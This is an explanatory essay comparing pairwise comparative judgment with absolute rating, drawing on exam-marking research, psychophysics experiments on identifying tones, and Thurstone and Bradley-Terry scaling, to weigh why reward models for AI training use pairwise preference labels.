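# Comparative judgment versus absolute rating, and the choice of pairwise labels for reward models

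## Two ways to ask for a judgment of quality

Absolute rating and comparative judgment are two ways to collect people's opinions about how good something is. In absolute rating, a judge gives one item a score or category on a scale, without a second item in view. In comparative judgment, the judge looks at two items (sometimes more) and says which has more of some quality. Schools mostly use absolute rating when they mark work. Early experimental psychologists used comparisons to study how people perceive physical qualities such as weight, loudness and brightness. In the 1920s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to build a scale from comparisons of things that have no physical measure, such as the excellence of handwriting or the seriousness of crimes. Exam boards, survey researchers and, more recently, AI developers have had to choose between the two methods.

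A teacher can judge two essays on the same question, A and B, in two ways. Under absolute rating, she reads A and gives it 64 out of 100, then reads B, perhaps the next day, and gives it 58. Under comparative judgment, she reads A and B together and records only that A is better. *Comparative judgement in education research* (Jones and Davies, 2023) describes the usual practice, in which several assessors make many such choices using a short criterion, such as "the better writing", and no mark scheme. A statistical model, usually the Bradley-Terry model, then turns the choices into a score for each piece of work, so both methods can produce numerical scores.

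"Absolute" is a slightly misleading word, because a teacher who gives an essay 64 is also comparing it with something, if only the last essay in the pile. *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) describes a mark as a judgment relative to the mark scheme, plus any error and bias in how the examiner interprets it. In practice, absolute rating differs from comparative judgment in that the judge has to keep the standard of comparison in mind instead of having it in front of them.

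### What goes wrong in a mark

In 1912, Starch and Elliott gave identical copies of one English paper to 142 English teachers and asked them to mark it out of 100. The marks ranged from 50 to 98, according to Meadows and Billington's *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (2005). Contrary to Starch and Elliott's expectation, mathematics teachers agreed even less. But each teacher marked only one paper, once, so the results don't show whether a low mark came from a harsh teacher or a hasty reading. To tell which, a researcher needs several marks from each teacher and must distinguish four kinds of error.

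Rater severity is a tendency to score all items lower than other raters do, or higher if the rater is lenient. Scale use is the habit of keeping to a narrow part of the scale or favoring its ends. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) gives the example of a rater who awards only 3s, 4s and 5s on a scale of 1 to 7. Random noise is the variation in marks when the same teacher rereads the same essay with the same standards. *Detecting Rater Effects with a Multi-Faceted Rating Scale Model* (1997) includes these three effects under slightly different names. Drift is change over time, as when a rater's severity differs between Monday and Friday.

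Suppose essay A deserves a 64 and essay B a 58. When the essays get separate marks, each error alone can put B ahead of A.

| Error | Separate marks | One teacher compares |
|---|---|---|
| None | A 64, B 58: A ahead | 64 against 58: picks A |
| Severity: Price marks 8 low, Quinn 4 high | Price gives A 56, Quinn gives B 62: B ahead | Price has 56 against 50, Quinn 68 against 62: both pick A |
| Scale use: Price halves every distance from 50 | Price gives A 57, Quinn gives B 58: B ahead | Price has 57 against 54: picks A |
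| Drift: Price marks 2 low on Monday, 10 low on Friday | B gets 56 on Monday, A gets 54 on Friday: B ahead | On Friday, 54 against 48: picks A |
| Noise: Price happens to read A 4 low and B 5 high | A 60, B 63: B ahead | 60 against 63: picks B |

Bramley (2007), in *Paired comparison methods*, a chapter on how British exam boards check their standards against one another, spells out the algebra for severity, following a 1978 paper by Andrich. Write S for the quality of a script, F for the severity of judge J and e for random error. The two scripts then make these impressions on the judge:

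D(J,A) = S(A) − F(J) + e(J,A)

D(J,B) = S(B) − F(J) + e(J,B)

The judge picks whichever impression is higher, so only the difference matters:

D(J,A) − D(J,B) = [S(A) − S(B)] + [e(J,A) − e(J,B)]

Severity cancels out, but the random errors accumulate because the judge now makes two readings that can each go wrong. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 marks, their difference has a standard deviation of √(25 + 25), or about 7.1 marks. With a true gap of 6 marks, Price will pick the weaker essay roughly one time in five.

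The same subtraction works on marks when one person marks both essays. Price would give them 56 and 50, and Quinn would give them 68 and 62, so the gap is 6 either way. Severity distorts the results when different people mark different items, which is how exam boards and labelling firms usually divide a large pile. Even then, if enough items are marked by more than one person, a statistical model can estimate each rater's severity and remove it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish did this for 15 raters who had scored summaries of news articles, most of them written by AI systems. After they adjusted for severity and scale use, two systems trained on human feedback ranked above the system with the highest raw average. Both methods can therefore remove severity, but ratings split among several people need planned overlap and a statistical model to do it.

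A teacher's use of the scale doesn't affect which of two essays she ranks higher, provided her habit lies only in how she writes down numbers. If Price bunches her marks because she cannot tell the essays apart, comparing them side by side may not help. Most of Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's raters gave the top score freely, and they leave open whether the summaries were good or the raters could not distinguish the levels. In removing the rater's scale habits, a comparison also discards the size of the gap, so a win by 6 marks is recorded the same way as a win by 30.

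Middle categories cause a related problem. In the exercises that paired comparison replaced, examiners could call a script's standard "the same" as their own board's, but they differed on how close two standards had to be to count as the same. Bramley notes that some researchers suspected a wide middle category made it almost certain that a study would find no difference between boards. Paired comparison avoids this problem only if ties aren't allowed.

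It is uncertain how much drift there is for comparison to cancel. Meadows and Billington cite one study that followed judges across ten years of examinations and found that their leniency stayed mostly steady, even after retraining before each session. In another, three groups judging school drama performances all changed in severity within a month, novices the most and experts the least. Comparison cancels drift only if the judge's severity stays the same while she judges both items. That is a safe assumption for two tones or patches of colour. But Bramley points out that Thurstone's judges could respond at once, while an examiner needs time to read each script, and a person can tire over twenty minutes of reading.

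The algebra also treats severity as one number per judge, and recent evidence contradicts that. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), reviewers scored recordings of an AI agent at work. Differences between fortnightly batches explained 1.4% of the variance in scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. Reviewers differed in severity mainly on questions of degree, such as whether a pause was too long, and hardly at all on questions of fact, such as whether the video froze. Severity that varies with the question may not cancel when a judge compares two essays. Suppose essay A is untidy, and Price takes 10 marks off for that while Quinn ignores it. Price now gives A 54 and B 58 and picks B, while Quinn picks A. Pairing essays can't remove this disagreement about what makes an essay good. Bramley therefore says the method requires judges to share, to some extent, one conception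 of quality.

An early study summarised in *What We Know About Grading* suggests that this limit matters. It split the variation in teachers' marks into four sources. Differences between schools' standards had no influence, and differences between individual teachers' standards had some. Teachers' inability to distinguish work of nearly equal merit and their different valuations of the elements of a paper both had more. Only the differences between teachers' standards correspond to severity, so if this old result is typical, the error that comparison cancels is smaller than the error that remains.

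Advocates of comparative judgment claim more than that a judge's severity cancels out. According to Jones and Davies, the method assumes that people are consistent when they make relative judgments and inconsistent when they make absolute ones. For example, people's estimates of an object's weight vary, but they agree about which of two objects is heavier. The cancellation of severity explains part of that consistency. Any further consistency has to come from judges making smaller random errors when they see two items together, which is a psychological claim that the arithmetic of cancellation cannot establish.

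### Agreeing, and being right

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent judgments of the same items agree. It has several forms, and a measurement of one can be a poor predictor of another.

Agreement between raters is the most familiar kind of reliability, but it can mean either that raters give identical marks or that their marks correlate. If Price always marks 12 points below Quinn, they never give an essay the same mark, yet their marks correlate perfectly. Raters can also give mostly identical marks that correlate weakly. Meadows and Billington mention a demonstration in which two judges agreed on 96% of cases while their scores correlated at only 0.39, which can happen when nearly every item falls in one category. Anyone who compares the reliability of marks with the reliability of comparisons has to check that the two figures measure the same thing.

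A rater may also disagree with her own earlier scores. At California State University, researchers slipped two essays into a very large batch and had the same readers score them a year apart on a six-point scale. According to Meadows and Billington, the readers repeated their score in only 20% of cases and came within one point in 58%. A one-point change could matter, because a 3 was a fail and a 4 was a pass. These figures reflect both drift and random noise, which two readings are not enough to separate.

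Internal consistency is the degree to which the parts of a single measurement agree. If Price gives separate marks for argument, evidence and organisation, and the three rise and fall together from essay to essay, the total is internally consistent. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. The rough counterpart in comparative judgment is scale separation reliability, the estimated share of the variance in the fitted scores that comes from true differences rather than estimation error.

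Validity is how far scores reflect the quality they are meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but always wrong. Its error resembles severity in a marker, and because the error is constant, the thermometer would still pick out the warmer of two days. It would be worse if Price and Quinn both favoured neat handwriting without noticing. If they picked the tidier essay in every comparison, they would pass any test of agreement, with each other or with their own earlier judgments, but their scores would be invalid as a measure of historical argument. Comparison doesn't help here, because the bias favours one essay of the pair over the other. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Compare the marking* describes a school trial in which something similar may have happened. Comparative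 judgment of mock English exams put most pupils roughly where their teachers expected, but there were a number of significant anomalies, which the teachers blamed on illegible scripts.

Low reliability also limits validity. In classical test theory, which treats each score as a true value plus random error, a test's validity can be no higher than the square root of its reliability, so scores with a reliability of 0.49 can correlate at most 0.7 with the thing they should measure. Raising reliability raises this limit but does not guarantee higher validity, and can even reduce it. Meadows and Billington observe that a stricter mark scheme makes markers agree more but may deny marks to a good answer that the scheme's writers did not foresee. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 scoring events, repeated scoring quickly made language models' essay marks stable, but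 on most of the essay sets they remained less accurate than a second trained human's.

### Where reward models come in

A reward model is trained on human judgments to predict how good an AI system's output is, and developers then use its predictions to train that system. In the standard procedure, a language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person says which is better. The record of that preference is called a pairwise label. The reward model learns from many such labels to give preferred answers higher scores than rejected ones. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well, without needing a person to read each new answer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano and colleagues applied it to video games and simulated robots in 2017, before it became a common way to train chatbots. The reward model can learn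 any mistakes that labellers make consistently. Some developers now do without labellers. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) still uses pairs, but a computer makes them by altering captions and prompts.

This procedure doesn't require pairs. A person could score each answer from 1 to 7, and the reward model could learn to predict the score. But the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls replacing such scores with comparisons the central move of the method. According to another textbook, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), one reason to use comparisons is that they handle inconsistencies in the reward values. That is a claim about human judges, and psychologists and exam researchers had been testing similar claims for decades before anyone trained a reward model.

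Companies may also choose comparisons because they are convenient. Jones and Davies list among their advantages that nobody has to write and validate a scoring rubric, that assessors usually need no training, and that each decision tends to be quick. These advantages would appeal to a company with temporary labellers and many outputs to judge, even if careful ratings were just as good. Companies do face pressure to economise. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes data collection as a critical bottleneck.

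Comparison cancels out differences in raters' severity, but overlapping ratings and a suitable model can do the same, so this advantage cannot settle whether evidence about human judgment or convenience justified pairwise labels. The evidence would need to show that people make fewer errors when they compare, and that their choices follow the quality the developer wants and not just each other's tastes. It would also have to carry over from weights and exam scripts to the output of AI systems. Exam researchers have not settled the matter even for exams. *The concurrent validity of comparative judgement outcomes compared with marks* reports that the method appears valid and highly reliable in many contexts, but that it is not entirely clear why it works as well as it does.

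## What psychophysics found about absolute judgment

Nobody knows the true mark of an essay, so a study of markers can show how much they disagree but seldom who is right. Experimenters who work with tones know exactly how loud or high each tone was. For this reason, *Relativity in Human Judgment* (Laming, 2025) replaces a bundle of exam scripts with a series of tones. Such experiments belong to psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, and they show that people are bad at judging even simple things one at a time.

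### Naming one tone at a time

The standard test of absolute judgment is absolute identification. The experimenter chooses a set of stimuli that differ in only one respect, such as tones of different pitch or lines of different length, and numbers them from lowest to highest. On each trial, the participant sees or hears one stimulus and tries to give its number. The experimenter then usually reveals the right answer.

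*Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) reports a typical absolute identification experiment with 120 students. Each student heard tones from a set of 6, 8 or 10, in random order. A tone played for half a second, the student pressed a number key, and the screen showed the correct number before the next tone began. This was repeated 840 times per student. The tones in a set were spaced 6% apart in frequency for half of the students and 12% apart for the other half.

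To compare sets of different sizes, researchers measure how much information the answers carry about the stimuli. The unit is the bit, which is the amount needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities. Naming one of four equally likely tones without error carries two bits, and naming one of eight carries three. Suppose a listener faces eight tones and can always tell which neighbouring pair a tone belongs to (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on) but has to guess within the pair. Her answer leaves two equally likely tones, or one bit of doubt:

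bits transmitted = log₂ 8 − log₂ 2 = 3 − 1 = 2

The listener names only half the tones correctly, but her answers carry as much information as if she had named four tones without error. In general, answers that carry T bits of information are equivalent to naming 2^T stimuli without error.

As an experimenter adds stimuli to the set, the number of bits transmitted rises and then levels off. Stewart and colleagues tabulated the upper limits from earlier experiments, and the right-hand column here shows some of them converted into numbers of stimuli.

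| What varies | Limit in bits | Worth this many stimuli |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of a smell | 1.5 | 3 |
| Saltiness | 1.7 | 3 |
| Frequency of a tone | 1.6 to 2.3 | 3 to 5 |
| Intensity of a tone | 1.9 to 2.2 | 4 to 5 |
| Brightness | 2.3 | 5 |
| Length of a line | 2.4 to 3.0 | 5 to 8 |
| Hue | 3.1 to 3.5 | 9 to 11 |
| Position between two marks | 3.2 to 3.9 | 9 to 15 |
| Angle of a line | 2.8 to 4.5 | 7 to 23 |

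The students at Warwick did worse than most. With the narrower spacing, they transmitted 1.26 bits whether the set had 6, 8 or 10 tones, so going from 6 tones to 10 added errors but no information.

These figures are low compared with the number of differences people can hear. According to Laming, listeners can just detect about 2,000 steps in pitch between 100 and 8,000 Hz when two tones are played one soon after the other. Yet when Irwin Pollack played single tones from that range for listeners to identify, they often confused them once there were five different tones. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, the paper that made the puzzle famous, Miller (1956) put Pollack's limit at 2.5 bits, or about six pitches. He also pointed out that a listener may be able to name five high tones in one session and five low tones in another, but still fail when all ten are in one series.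 People with absolute pitch can name 50 or 60 notes, an exception Miller admitted he couldn't explain.

Moving the stimuli further apart helps only a little. Braida and Durlach, in a 1972 experiment that Laming describes, used ten levels of loudness and varied the gap between neighbours from a quarter of a decibel to six decibels. Information rose over the three narrowest spacings and then levelled off. Doubling the spacing in the Warwick experiment brought the students from 1.26 bits to between 1.39 and 1.52. If hearing were the limit, wider gaps should have helped much more. Stewart and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in turning what one has heard into a number.

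Accuracy also depends on where a stimulus sits in the set. People do best on the lowest and highest stimuli and worst on those in the middle, so a graph of accuracy dips in the middle. Part of the dip arises because there are fewer ways to be wrong at the ends, where a listener can mistake the lowest tone only for a higher one. Correcting for this makes the dip much shallower. But two neighbouring stimuli that people tell apart almost perfectly when they are the only ones in the set become hard to identify when others surround them. Practice has usually helped only a little, though in some later studies people learned to identify well over nine stimuli.

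### The pull of the last item

Errors in these experiments depend partly on earlier trials. People tend to call a tone louder than it is after a loud tone and quieter than it is after a quiet one, which psychologists call assimilation. Tones from two to about five trials back seem to have a weaker effect in the opposite direction, called contrast. Stewart and colleagues knew of no absolute identification experiment in which researchers had looked for strong sequence effects and failed to find them.

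Their explanation, the relative judgment model, is that the listener notices how far the new tone is from the last one and adds that distance to the last tone's number. If the screen has just shown 4 and the new tone seems three steps higher, she answers 7 without consulting any lasting memory of how tone 7 sounds.

In the model, the perceived difference on trial n depends on the ratio of the two physical magnitudes X:

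D(n) = A ln[X(n) / X(n−1)]

A is a constant for the kind of stimulus. The listener partly confuses this difference with earlier ones, so what she works with is

C(n) = D(n) + α₁D(n−1) + α₂D(n−2) + …

where each α lies between 0 and 1 and gets smaller for older differences. She then converts C(n) into steps and adds it to F(n−1), the number that the screen showed on the previous trial:

R(n) = F(n−1) + C(n)/λ + ρσZ

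Here λ is the size of difference the listener counts as one step, Z is a standard normal random error, σ sets the size of that error, and ρ is the number of answers still possible. If there are ten tones and the new one is higher than the last, six answers remain if the last was number 4, but only four if it was number 6. In the model, the listener spreads a fixed capacity over the remaining answers, so her errors grow with their number.

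Assimilation and contrast both follow from the confusion between differences. Suppose α₁ is 0.2, the older terms are negligible, and the listener hears tones 2, 8 and 5. The true difference between the last two is −3, but her judgment of it also includes a fifth of the earlier difference of +6. Ignoring random error, she answers 8 − 3 + 1.2 = 6.2, which is shifted from 5 towards the preceding 8 (assimilation) and away from the 2 before it (contrast). The model also explains the bow. With ten tones in random order, an average of 4.6 answers are still possible when the new tone is number 1, and 6.6 when it is number 5, so judgments of the middle tones are noisier. Because λ adjusts to the spacing, moving the tones further apart doesn't help.

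A model with this many adjustable parts can fit many different results, so experiments that test its central idea are better evidence than its fit. In one such experiment, Stewart and Chater asked people to identify eight loudnesses, each presented either as a pure tone or as a hiss. When the type of sound changed from one trial to the next, the previous sound had less influence on the answer, and people became less accurate, as one would expect if they needed the previous sound to judge the new one. If that influence were only a bias in an otherwise absolute judgment, weakening it should have made them more accurate.

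*Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure* (Stewart and Matthews, 2009) recounts a second test, in which the experimenters occasionally lied about the right answer. When they told people that the third tone was number 4, people became more likely to call the fourth tone number 5 in the next judgment. This is good evidence that people use the last answer they were given, but it doesn't show that they use nothing else. A rival model that includes lasting memories can also reproduce the result.

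Stewart and colleagues also report evidence against the strict form of their view. In experiments by Ward and Lockhead, the whole set of loudnesses changed from one day to the next, and people's answers were biased towards the previous day's numbering. Some memory of absolute loudness must therefore have lasted overnight. Stewart and colleagues suggest that this memory may be too vague to identify sounds with, or that people for some reason don't use it.

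### Is any judgment absolute?

Laming goes further than the relative judgment model. In 1984 he argued that, with few exceptions, people judge continuous sensory qualities such as loudness relative to the immediate context. In the preface to his 2025 book, he states the idea without those qualifications: "all judgments are comparisons of one thing with another". In his account, people use even the size of a difference only coarsely. They register whether the new stimulus is much less than the last, less, equal, more or much more, and those five possibilities set the limit of about five.

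For some attributes, people can identify the equivalent of more than five stimuli, which Laming explains by reference points that they carry with them or find in the display. The vertical and horizontal help with angles, yellow may help with colour, and a pointer between two scale marks can be judged against each mark. This explanation is plausible but a little convenient, because Laming's own table also includes several results for area and line length equivalent to between six and eight stimuli. An experiment with a deliberate reference point gives only limited support. When Pollack announced and played tone number 3 before the tone to be identified, accuracy rose to the equivalent of 10.6 stimuli if the second tone was also number 3, but it didn't improve for the neighbouring tones.

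The broader claim is also hard to refute, because it covers both a marker who compares each essay with a remembered grade B essay and one who compares it with the previous essay. Lockhead (2004), in *Absolute judgments are relative*, allows for both, arguing that people judge in relation to contexts and memories. The difference matters for marking because a marker with a stable memory of a typical grade B essay could apply the same standard all week, while the standard of a marker who relies on the previous essay changes with every script.

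Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007) argued that the relative judgment model makes a wrong prediction about large jumps between successive stimuli. If tone 1 comes before tone 10, nine answers are still possible, so the model predicts that the noise will be large and the answer often wrong. In an experiment on line lengths, however, people were more accurate after the largest jumps than after middling ones. The critics could adjust the model to reproduce this result, but the adjustment spoiled its account of how well people distinguish neighbouring stimuli.

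Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* (2007), confirmed the critics' observation by finding the same rise in accuracy in three more data sets. When he fitted the model to each person's answers instead of to averages, it produced the rise, but still made it too small. The fit improved when he changed the model so that people could sometimes compare the new stimulus with the one two trials back. After tones 9 and 1, for instance, a listener who hears tone 10 can compare it with the 9. But Stewart acknowledges that if people can reach back to any earlier stimulus, the model becomes one in which they compare each stimulus with a store of lasting memories. He suggests that relative and absolute models lie at two ends of a continuum, according to how long the memories last.

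In 2009 Scott Brown, Marley, Dodds and Heathcote raised a more basic objection, that purely relative models can't account for judgments of unevenly spaced stimuli. An earlier experiment of the same kind used tones at 54, 60 and 62 decibels. Going up one number takes six decibels from the first tone but only two from the second, so a listener can't use a single rule to turn differences into numbers. Stewart and Matthews answered that the listener could learn a separate rule for each previous number. After "1", a rise of six decibels means "2", and after "2", a rise of two means "3". The listener can learn these rules from differences and feedback, without remembering how loud each tone is. Their version of the relative model fitted the 2009 data about as well as the critics' preferred model.

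But the table is itself a lasting memory of how the set is laid out. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* (Guest, Adelman and Kent, 2016) notes that relative theorists call it relative knowledge, while absolute theorists call it long-term memory. By this stage the two sides disagree more about terminology than about what people can do.

Guest and colleagues tried a more direct test by having people make the comparison openly. In their first experiment, 22 students identified eight lines, each 16% longer than the next shortest. The students also did a matching task, in which they had to find the line equal in length to a target surrounded by all eight. They were more accurate at matching, but both tasks produced a bow and similar confusions between neighbouring lines. Guest and colleagues take this as a sign that identification also involves comparing a stimulus with the whole set,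 which people hold in memory. The inference is loose, because the two bows differed significantly in shape and similar errors can have different causes.

In the second experiment, 16 other students saw the same lines one at a time and reported how many steps, from 0 to 7, each differed from the one before. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. When a line was the same as the last one, the students correctly answered 0 only 35% of the time. On the larger jumps they did no better than chance. The researchers then added each reported jump to the previous line's number, to see how well people would identify lines if they did it by judging the change from the previous line. The result was much less accurate than the students who had simply identified the lines, and if anything it was most accurate in the middle of the range, where real identification is worst.

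This result counts against the relative judgment model but doesn't rule it out. People might use differences without being able to report them, and the feedback in this task gave the size of the jump, not the line's place in the set. Guest and colleagues accept both points but doubt that either explains such poor performance on repeated lines. They judge that the evidence as a whole leans slightly towards some absolute memory. For example, under the relative model, a longer pause between trials should reduce contrast by weakening the confusion between differences, but experiments have found that contrast grows. Although the leading rival model, SAMBA, relies on a memory of the two ends of the range, its designers also had to assume that people used the previous stimulus as a reference on 62.5% of trials to match one set of data.

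The students in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* had to say how far apart two lines were, but a judge of paired essays only has to say which is better, which seems to be much easier. In the Warwick experiment, only 1.2% of answers put a tone on the wrong side of the one before it. That figure somewhat understates the errors, because repeating the last number didn't count as a mistake, but it shows that people rarely get the direction wrong even when they are poor at naming the tones.

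### From tones to essays

Laming warns that results with tones need not hold for exam scripts. He adds that the teachers who mark scripts could also serve as listeners in a laboratory, so any difference in results must come from the material. Scripts differ from tones in ways that could matter a lot.

Tones in these experiments vary in only one respect, whereas essays vary in many. *Absolute Identification with Simple and Complex Stimuli* opens with the familiar observation that people can perfectly identify only a handful of line lengths but thousands of letters and words. Miller describes an experiment by Pollack and Ficks in which tones varied in six respects and listeners rated each respect separately. Their ratings transmitted 7.2 bits of information, enough to distinguish about 150 categories. Each separate judgment was crude, averaging only 1.2 bits, about half of what people manage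 when pitch or loudness varies alone. An examiner who gives separate marks for argument, evidence and organisation may likewise distinguish more than five kinds of essay.

The marker may still be unable to distinguish more than five levels of quality, just as a person can recognise thousands of faces without being able to sort them into thousands of degrees of beauty. To give an essay an overall score, she has to weigh its many features and place it on a single scale. The experiments on tones can't show whether the usual limit applies to that kind of scale.

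Rating is also less demanding than identification. People who misidentify a stimulus are usually off by one step and sometimes by two. That counts as a wrong answer in an identification task, but giving a 5 to an answer that deserves a 6 is only a small error in a rating. This suggests that the limit is an argument against very fine scales, not against all rating scales. Miller remarks that psychologists had long used seven-point rating scales because finer categories seemed to add little, and that Pollack's results supported this, at least for pitch. A mark out of 100 suggests far more precision than most people could achieve with tones, but the laboratory results don't rule out scoring AI answers from 1 to 7.

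Sequence effects carry over to rating more readily than the limit does. In magnitude estimation, people assign whatever number seems to suit a stimulus. They have no set of labels to learn and there is no right answer, so the task is closer to a rater's. Laming describes a 1977 experiment in which four people each made about 1,620 such estimates of loudness. The previous trial materially affected each estimate, but earlier trials had almost no effect. The weak effect of earlier trials also casts doubt on contrast, since an old stimulus may appear to matter only because its effect passes from trial to trial. Some psychologists had hoped that omitting the standard for comparison would keep the influence of context small. Foley, Cross and O'Reilly (1990), in *Pervasiveness and magnitude of context effects*, tested this with triangles of very different sizes and present their results as evidence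 that these estimates are relative too.

A marker or labeller may be worse off than a listener in the laboratory, because nobody tells her the right score after each item. If the relative judgment model is correct, she has to base each score on her last one, including its errors. When Stewart and colleagues simulated this with ten tones, removing feedback reduced the information that answers carried about the tone from 1.23 bits to 0.73 and steeply increased the influence of the previous answer. These figures come from a model, but experiments with people also find that the previous answer matters more without feedback.

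The largest gap in the argument is the assumption that people can compare essays as well as they compare tones. People can tell two tones apart almost perfectly, even when they can't name either, but the early study of grading suggested that teachers struggle to separate work of nearly equal merit. How much comparison helps depends on how well people can tell the actual items apart, and experiments on loudness can't measure that for essays.

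Laboratory experiments do show that a person rating a long series is probably already comparing each item with whatever came before it. Someone scoring AI answers may therefore be comparing each one with a reply to a quite different request. The experiment with tones and hisses suggests that this makes a poor reference, because accuracy fell when the previous sound was of another kind. Showing two answers to the same request side by side gives the judge a relevant comparison that she doesn't have to remember. This supports showing answers together, but it doesn't by itself justify recording only which one won, since the judge could just as well score each answer.

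## How pairwise choices become a scale

A single comparison doesn't record how far apart two items are, but repeated comparisons can recover the gap because people are inconsistent. If a judge picks essay A over essay B 55% of the time, the essays are probably close in quality, whereas a rate of 95% suggests they are probably far apart. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) turned this idea into a formula, and reward models use a closely related one.

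### Thurstone's law

Thurstone supposed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it. The same handwriting sample may seem excellent in the morning and only good in the afternoon. In his model, these impressions follow a bell curve. The centre of the curve is the item's place on the latent scale, an unobserved scale of quality shared by all the items, and the curve is wider for more ambiguous items. A judge comparing two items picks the one that seems better at that moment.

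Write S(A) and S(B) for the centres of the two curves, σ(A) and σ(B) for their standard deviations, and r for the correlation between the two impressions in one comparison. The share of comparisons that A wins determines x(AB), a number of standard deviations that can be looked up in a table of the normal curve. It is 0 if A wins half the time, 0.52 for 70% and 1.28 for 90%. The law is then

S(A) − S(B) = x(AB) × √[σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2rσ(A)σ(B)]

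The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. In the earlier example, the teacher Price picked the weaker essay about one time in five because the true gap was 6 marks and the standard deviation was 7.1 marks. Thurstone's law reverses that calculation. If A wins 80% of the time, x is 0.84, and the gap is 0.84 × 7.1, or about 6 marks.

A judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both items, which raises the correlation r and makes the difference between them less noisy. The mood partly cancels out of the comparison, as a judge's severity does. Contrast lowers r and makes the difference noisier, because a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse. Thurstone thought it safe to set r to zero for complex items such as handwriting.

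In its full form the law has more unknowns than anyone can solve for, since r could differ for every pair. Even if r is the same throughout, a researcher needs at least five items. Thurstone therefore offered simpler versions, of which the simplest, Case V, assumes that r is zero and that all items have the same standard deviation. With that standard deviation as the unit, the law becomes

S(A) − S(B) = √2 × x(AB)

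An essay that wins 70% of the time is then 0.74 units better than its rival.

Thurstone's Case V assumes equal standard deviations, which can distort the scale. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes three specimens, each more ambiguous than the last. Suppose the standard deviations are 1 for A, 1.5 for B and 2.25 for C, and that B lies 1 unit above A and C lies 1.5 units above B. B then beats A 71% of the time, and C beats B equally often, so Case V would treat the two unequal gaps as equal. Thurstone thought Case V might be adequate for rough measurement, but warned that its assumption "should not be made without experimental test".

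Jones and Davies cite this law as the source of their assumption that people compare more consistently than they rate. Thurstone makes no such claim in his paper and doesn't test comparisons against ratings. If anything, he stressed the opposite in his study of crimes, pointing out that every comparison combines two errors of observation. The law is therefore not evidence that developers were right to prefer comparisons.

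### The seriousness of crimes

That study, which Thurstone reported in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, covered 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide. Thurstone arranged them in all 171 possible pairs and asked 266 University of Chicago students to underline the more serious offence in each pair. They had to choose even if they were guessing. In one pair, 75.4% thought forgery worse than bootlegging.

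Each student judged each pair only once, so these percentages measure disagreement among students, not changes in one student's judgment. To apply the law, Thurstone had to assume that opinions within the group were spread around a common average in the same way as one person's impressions. He called this assumption a weak point in the argument.

He converted the percentages into distances, averaged them for each offence and set vagrancy, which the students judged least serious, at zero. All four sex offences scored as more serious than any of the property offences. He then used the scale to predict the percentages. Seduction scored 2.27 and forgery 1.56, a gap of 0.71. The estimated standard deviation of the difference was 0.75, so the gap was 0.94 standard deviations. This implies that 83% of students would call seduction worse, and 82% did.

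Some predictions were wrong by 6 or 7 percentage points, and a few by 8 or 9. Thurstone thought this was as close as one could expect with 266 students. His judgment was a little generous, because the standard error from chance is at most about 3 points, so errors of 8 or 9 should occur only once or twice in 171 pairs. He also predicted the same percentages he had used to build the scale, which makes the fit look better than it would on new pairs. Still, the scale reproduced 171 percentages fairly well with fewer than forty fitted numbers.

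For one pair of offences, the scores reversed the students' direct comparison. Although 56% thought homicide worse than rape, rape got the higher score because of how students judged each against the other 17 offences. Thurstone suggested that this might be chance, which is plausible, since 56% is only about two standard errors from an even split.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Exam researchers and AI developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already described it in the 1920s, in work on chess. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect many ways to derive it. One of the simplest begins with the assumption that odds multiply along a chain:

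odds(A beats C) = odds(A beats B) × odds(B beats C)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so log-odds behave like distances along a line. Each item can therefore have a score s such that

log[P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)] = s(A) − s(B)

which is the same as

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[s(A) − s(B)])

Suppose A beats B in 7 of 10 comparisons, and B beats C in 7 of 10. The odds are 7/3 in each case, and the natural logarithm of 7/3 is 0.847. A is therefore 0.847 above B and 1.69 above C. The odds that A beats C are 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, a probability of about 84%, even if nobody has compared them.

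Case V gives 85% for the same data. The two models differ only in the distribution of the random error, which is normal in Thurstone's model and Gumbel in Bradley-Terry. The Gumbel distribution describes the largest of many random values. Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted models are usually very similar.

The prediction of 84% can be checked. Suppose judges now compare A with C ten times and A wins only 5. No set of scores fits all three results exactly, so the researcher looks for the scores that make the results most probable. The probability of the results, given the scores, is called the likelihood:

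L = P(A beats B)⁷ P(B beats A)³ × P(B beats C)⁷ P(C beats B)³ × P(A beats C)⁵ P(C beats A)⁵

The likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the model assigned to the winner of each comparison. It is highest when every item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A has won 12 of its 20 comparisons, and scores of 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C match that total. With these scores, A's expected win rate is 57% against B and 63% against C, while its observed rates are 70% and 50%.

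*Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) gives a test for such discrepancies, which compares the model with one that gives each pair its own probability. Here the test statistic is 2.2, below the usual threshold of 3.8, so the discrepancies aren't large enough to reject the model. With 100 comparisons per pair and the same percentages, the statistic would be 22. A good fit to a small set of comparisons is therefore weak evidence that the items lie on one line.

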